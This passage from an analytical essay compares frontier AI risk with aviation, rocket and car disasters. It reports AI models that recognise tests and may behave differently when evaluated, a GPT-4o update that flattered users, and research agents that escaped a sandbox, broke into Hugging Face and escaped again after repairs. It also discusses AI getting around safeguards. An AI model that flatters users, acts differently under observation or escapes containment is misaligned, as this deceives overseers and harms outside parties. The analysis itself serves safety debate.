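The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices. It comes from a search for patterns after the planned tests had failed. The effect appeared when both players had just chosen Safe, and was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

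Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition itself made them less careful. They also had no customers, safety staff or regulator, and a setback harmed nobody else. Companies that stand to lose billions might be more cautious than strangers playing for £2, or less cautious if most of the harm would fall on other people. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may have no finishing line. In a continuing race, a company with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed than one with a rival close behind.

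### Do markets remove reckless companies?

Competition would improve safety over time if careless companies reliably went out of business. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that cutting corners is often an advantage, because it gets products to market sooner and at lower cost. On their If Anyone Builds It website, they cite Boeing and Volkswagen as examples of careless companies that survived.

But Boeing and Volkswagen are selected cases too, chosen because they survived. Takata went bankrupt, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis about a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian. A fairer test would measure what usually happens to companies after a serious failure.

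The penalty an airline suffers for a crash is usually small. Rose describes a study of 62 fatal crashes of passenger flights between 1962 and 1985. The airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the next trading day. Passengers hardly reacted to crashes before deregulation, but after deregulation, when they had more choice, an airline lost about 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months of the crash. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 13 accidents, but it suggests that competition gave passengers more power to punish an airline.

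Aircraft makers also tend to recover quickly. In the first two weeks after a DC-10 crashed in Iowa in 1989, about one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided the plane. Within eight weeks, bookings were within 10% of their earlier level.

The main exception was another DC-10 crash, in Chicago in 1979, which killed 273 people. Shares in its maker, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10% in four days, and by another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every DC-10. Rose thought investors might have been reacting more to the regulator than to any damage to the company's reputation. Boeing's losses on the 737 MAX also came largely from that plane's grounding.

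The fate of the new airlines is also weak evidence that markets drive out dangerous firms. Most of the 19 that Barnett and Higgins studied had closed by 1991, but 16 of them had never had a fatal crash, and the closures were mostly for reasons other than safety.

### When rivalry rewards safety

Competition can favour a careful company if customers, insurers or regulators notice that it is careful. Hunt (2020), then an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that business leaders should help develop better rules for AI in industries such as aviation and health care, because good rules would speed up its adoption. Without such rules, he expected progress to be slow and accidents more likely. If he is right, a company that can prove its system is safe may reach these markets before a competitor that develops its system faster but less carefully.

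Airlines already meet many of the conditions for this. A crash is public, the airline's own customers and crew are on board, and insurers charge more afterwards. One study Rose cites found that an airline at fault paid extra liability premiums over the next five years totalling about 90% of a normal year's premium. From 1970 to 1980, small airlines that flew as partners of a larger one, Allegheny, matched the safety record of the jet airlines, although commuter airlines as a whole did much worse. This may be partly because Allegheny had its own reputation to protect.

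Emissions testing meets almost none of these conditions. Nobody sees the extra pollution from one car, the harm falls on strangers, and customers prefer a lenient test, so competition rewards garages that pass cars that should fail.

Customers notice everyday faults in AI products, as airline passengers notice crashes, but safeguards against misuse, like emissions tests, mainly protect other people. Competition could therefore make AI models more reliable while weakening these safeguards.

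The number of competitors may matter less than whether there is any competition. In Chile, most of the damage came with the second firm. If AI safeguards respond to competition in the same way, a merger that reduced five leading developers to four would do little to restore them. Rose's findings on profits also suggest watching the smaller developers with the least money. However, a company that loses money may feel little pressure while investors are eager to fund it.

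## Where frontier AI differs from aircraft, rockets and cars

The research on airlines and garages, like the famous disasters, concerns machines that engineers understood fairly well. Applying it to AI requires allowing for how AI models differ from aircraft and cars. The comparison overstates the danger in some respects, because AI developers have remedies that Boeing and Takata lacked, and understates it in others.

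### No agreed measure of safety

NASA's engineers could measure how much of an O-ring had burned, but AI developers have no comparable measurement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), mature industries often require a system to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give dependable numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

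Standard tests can miss a serious change in a model. Bengio and colleagues describe a study that trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Nobody knows how general this problem is. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, calls the gap between test results and safety a plausible pattern, not a settled law.

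Older industries could not measure everything either. NASA's managers and engineers disagreed by a factor of 1,000 about the chance of losing a shuttle, and the FAA guessed how often pilots would fail to cope with MCAS. But these industries did have standards for individual parts. Without such standards, an AI developer could drift a long way before anyone noticed, so the comparison with Challenger may understate the danger. The comparison may also be unfair to a developer that releases a model after ambiguous tests, because that developer may not have broken any agreed norm.

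### Models that recognise a test

Many AI models can often tell a test from real use, which a car in a crash test cannot do. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of AI models being tested and 333 of people really using them, and asked 12 models which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rank the test record as more likely to be a test about 89% of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

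This experiment shows that models can recognise a test when asked to, but it doesn't show that they act on it. Li and colleagues cite some evidence that they do, from experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of being tested changed its behaviour on safety tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, confirmed that such models can recognise tests too. It warns that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

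Suppose a model acts dangerously in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and never acts dangerously in those. Its developer will measure a rate of 0.2%. Running ten times as many tests will reduce the random error in that figure but won't bring it closer to 1%.

Cars have also been built to cheat on tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that reduced a diesel car's emissions when it detected an official test, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. AI developers can likewise test a model in conditions that closely resemble ordinary use. Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI in which a model rewrites the last answer in a real conversation.

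Someone at Volkswagen had to decide to cheat on emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, so investigators may find no incriminating email or line of code. The comparison with Volkswagen therefore understates the problem with AI. The Boeing comparison does too, because Boeing misjudged how pilots would react to MCAS, but the aircraft did not fly differently when the FAA was observing it.

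### Withdrawing a faulty model

When a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can repair every copy at once, so the comparison with cars and aircraft is too pessimistic for these models. OpenAI did this within days for a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

A developer still has to notice a fault before repairing it, and the repair cannot undo harm already done or take back dangerous instructions that a user has saved. Withdrawing a model can also disrupt businesses that depend on it, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate.

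A developer that publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 4, cannot recall them. Websites can remove their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has the model can share it or retrain it to remove its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends research on pre-release tests of what a model could do if someone deliberately retrained it to cause harm.

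Even if a company withdraws a hosted model because of a dangerous ability, the public may be able to download a model with the same ability within months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Thieves could make the withdrawn model available sooner by stealing its weights, though there was no confirmed public case of this by December 2025.

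Developers sometimes judge a release by how much it adds to the risk from what is already available. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate. If each new model increases the existing risk by 10%, ten models multiply it by 2.6, even though no single release looks alarming. NASA made a similar mistake with the space shuttle's O-rings, but it could ground the shuttle, whereas nobody can take back a published model.

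### One fault shared by millions of users

Suppose that 100 hospitals each use a different diagnostic system, and that each system independently has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault this year. On average, one hospital will have a faulty system, and the chance that ten or more hospitals will have one is about 1 in 13 million. If all 100 hospitals use the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that every hospital has the fault at once.

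The second arrangement is worse if the hospitals rely on one another in an emergency. Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed AI models can have the same weaknesses, so switching to another model might not help much.

Every 737 MAX had the same version of MCAS, and tens of millions of cars had Takata's inflators, but these shared faults needed a local trigger, such as a broken sensor or years of humidity. Accidents therefore happened one at a time, and investigators had a chance to prevent the next. A bad update to a chatbot, by contrast, can affect everyone who uses it that day. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o to a service with hundreds of millions of users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

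Ordinary software has this weakness too. Kroll and colleagues cite a faulty update to popular security software that disrupted transport and financial markets. In this respect, AI is more like other software than like aircraft or cars, and comparing it with physical products understates the risk. But relying on one model also has an advantage, because its developer has the resources to test it much more thoroughly than 100 hospitals could each test their own.

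### Dangers before release

The Apollo 1 and R-16 disasters happened before the spacecraft or missile had entered service, and the people they killed were at the launch site. An AI model that is still being tested can harm people far from the company testing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were running mainly on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

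No customer had bought this model, so buyers could not punish OpenAI by switching to a rival's product, and there was nothing to recall. Hugging Face might still have other legal claims. But the incident would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York, according to *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*, an article from AEI, an American think tank. By contrast, Boeing needs the FAA's permission even to fly a prototype.

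The comparison with cars understates the problem of AI that is used only inside the company that built it. Much of what made cars safer, including crash ratings and product liability, depended on products reaching the market. Similar measures would do little about a model that only the developer's staff can use. The leading companies have internal systems that are more capable than their public ones, so outsiders may know least about the most capable models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for ways to alert outside authorities when a company's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold.

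Internal use has the advantage that fewer people have access to the model and the developer can monitor everything it does, though OpenAI was not doing so in the tests that went wrong in July.

### Developers who warn about their own products

Several AI companies publicly warn that their own technology could cause a catastrophe, whereas Boeing played down the dangers of MCAS and NASA's managers played down those of the shuttle.

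These warnings sometimes come with action. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli called it peculiar that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail. But Ford sold the Pinto after its crash tests had exposed the weak fuel tank, so OpenAI's decision could have gone the other way.

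In the earlier testing model, knowing the true hazard would have cut the overconfident firm's chance of a serious accident from 8% to 0.8%. Many of the people behind the historical disasters underestimated the danger, so greater awareness might have prevented some of those disasters. But the hurried firm in the model already knows the true hazard and stops testing early because delay is expensive, so another warning would not change its decision.

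A warning about AI in general is also different from knowledge of a particular fault. Everyone at Boeing knew that aircraft could crash.

Awareness may change incentives indirectly. Kroll and colleagues point out that leading AI experts can choose their employer, and do move based on how serious a company seems about safety. A developer that looks careless could lose the staff it needs to compete. A company's public warnings could also be used against it in court, since it would struggle to argue that it had never considered a danger it had itself described in print.

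The opposing argument is that awareness changes little if the same people remain under pressure to ship. Barkett and colleagues observe that warning about AI has become part of some developers' commercial identity, so a company can benefit from appearing careful without giving anyone the power to stop a release. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when others saw the role as a formality. They argue that an organisation has to agree in advance that certain objections will be decisive, rather than debate each one as a deadline approaches. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold Astra but told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

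AI developers are therefore probably more aware of risk in general than the comparison with Boeing and NASA suggests, but there is less reason to expect them to act better than Boeing and NASA did when waiting becomes expensive.

### Is AI an ordinary technology?

Kroll and colleagues think people exaggerate how different AI is. They argue that harm comes from the whole system of software, staff, managers and incentives, as it did in earlier disasters, and that safety science already has methods for studying such systems. One of their examples is an American health-care algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its developers used past medical costs to estimate how ill people were. Because of inequality, Black patients had lower costs than others with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that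 their measure would cause it.

Kroll and colleagues also cite site reliability engineering, a practice at large technology companies, as proof that organisations can manage complex, constantly changing software. Engineers and managers agree in advance how much downtime a service can have. If it exceeds that allowance, they delay new features until it is reliable again. Managers can usually override the rule, but they have to account for it afterwards. Kroll and colleagues concede that the practice works partly because reliability is in the company's long-term interest, and that regulators may have to impose the rule where safety conflicts with profit.

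For this reason they reject talk of existential risk, the idea that AI could destroy humanity or its future. They think such talk focuses on hypothetical inventions and distracts from the people existing systems are already harming.

The opposing view is that the engineering comparison does not fit AI systems that can act on their own. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that AI differs from conventional technology because it can plan, use tools, do many kinds of tasks, operate on a large scale and help develop further technology. An engineer can list the ways a valve might fail, but a system that plans may get around a safeguard in a way its designers never considered, and try another if they block the first.

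Sienicki and Sienicki do not claim that such a system would have to be hostile or seek power, and they acknowledge that many catastrophic scenarios depend on abilities nobody has demonstrated. They also count organisational failure and competition among the possible causes, so they do not dismiss the lessons of past disasters.

Kroll and colleagues refuse to consider hypothetical dangers, which is in tension with their own advice. They blame some disasters on a failure to imagine what could go wrong, and recommend exercises in which a team assumes its project has failed and works out why. A team could use this exercise to study how an AI system might escape its developer's control. They also leave open whether one of safety science's main methods, which maps how each part of a system controls the others, will work for software that learns from examples instead of following written instructions.

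The two views lead to different predictions. If AI is an ordinary technology, serious incidents should depend mainly on how well a company is run, so two developers with equally capable models should have very different records if one is run better. Investigators should usually find a warning that somebody missed or ignored. Clear responsibility and the power to stop work should keep incidents rare even as models improve. If autonomy makes AI too different for the comparison to hold, incidents should become more frequent or more serious as models become more capable, even at well-run companies. Investigators should find more cases in which staff followed good procedures and the system got around them.

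OpenAI's July incident fits both views. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That looks like an ordinary organisational failure. But the agents also got out again after OpenAI had made repairs, as people worried about autonomy would expect. Kroll and colleagues would find it much harder to explain a similar escape from a company that monitored its tests and acted on the first alert. Years of safe operation at such a company, with increasingly capable agents, would count against the worry about autonomy.
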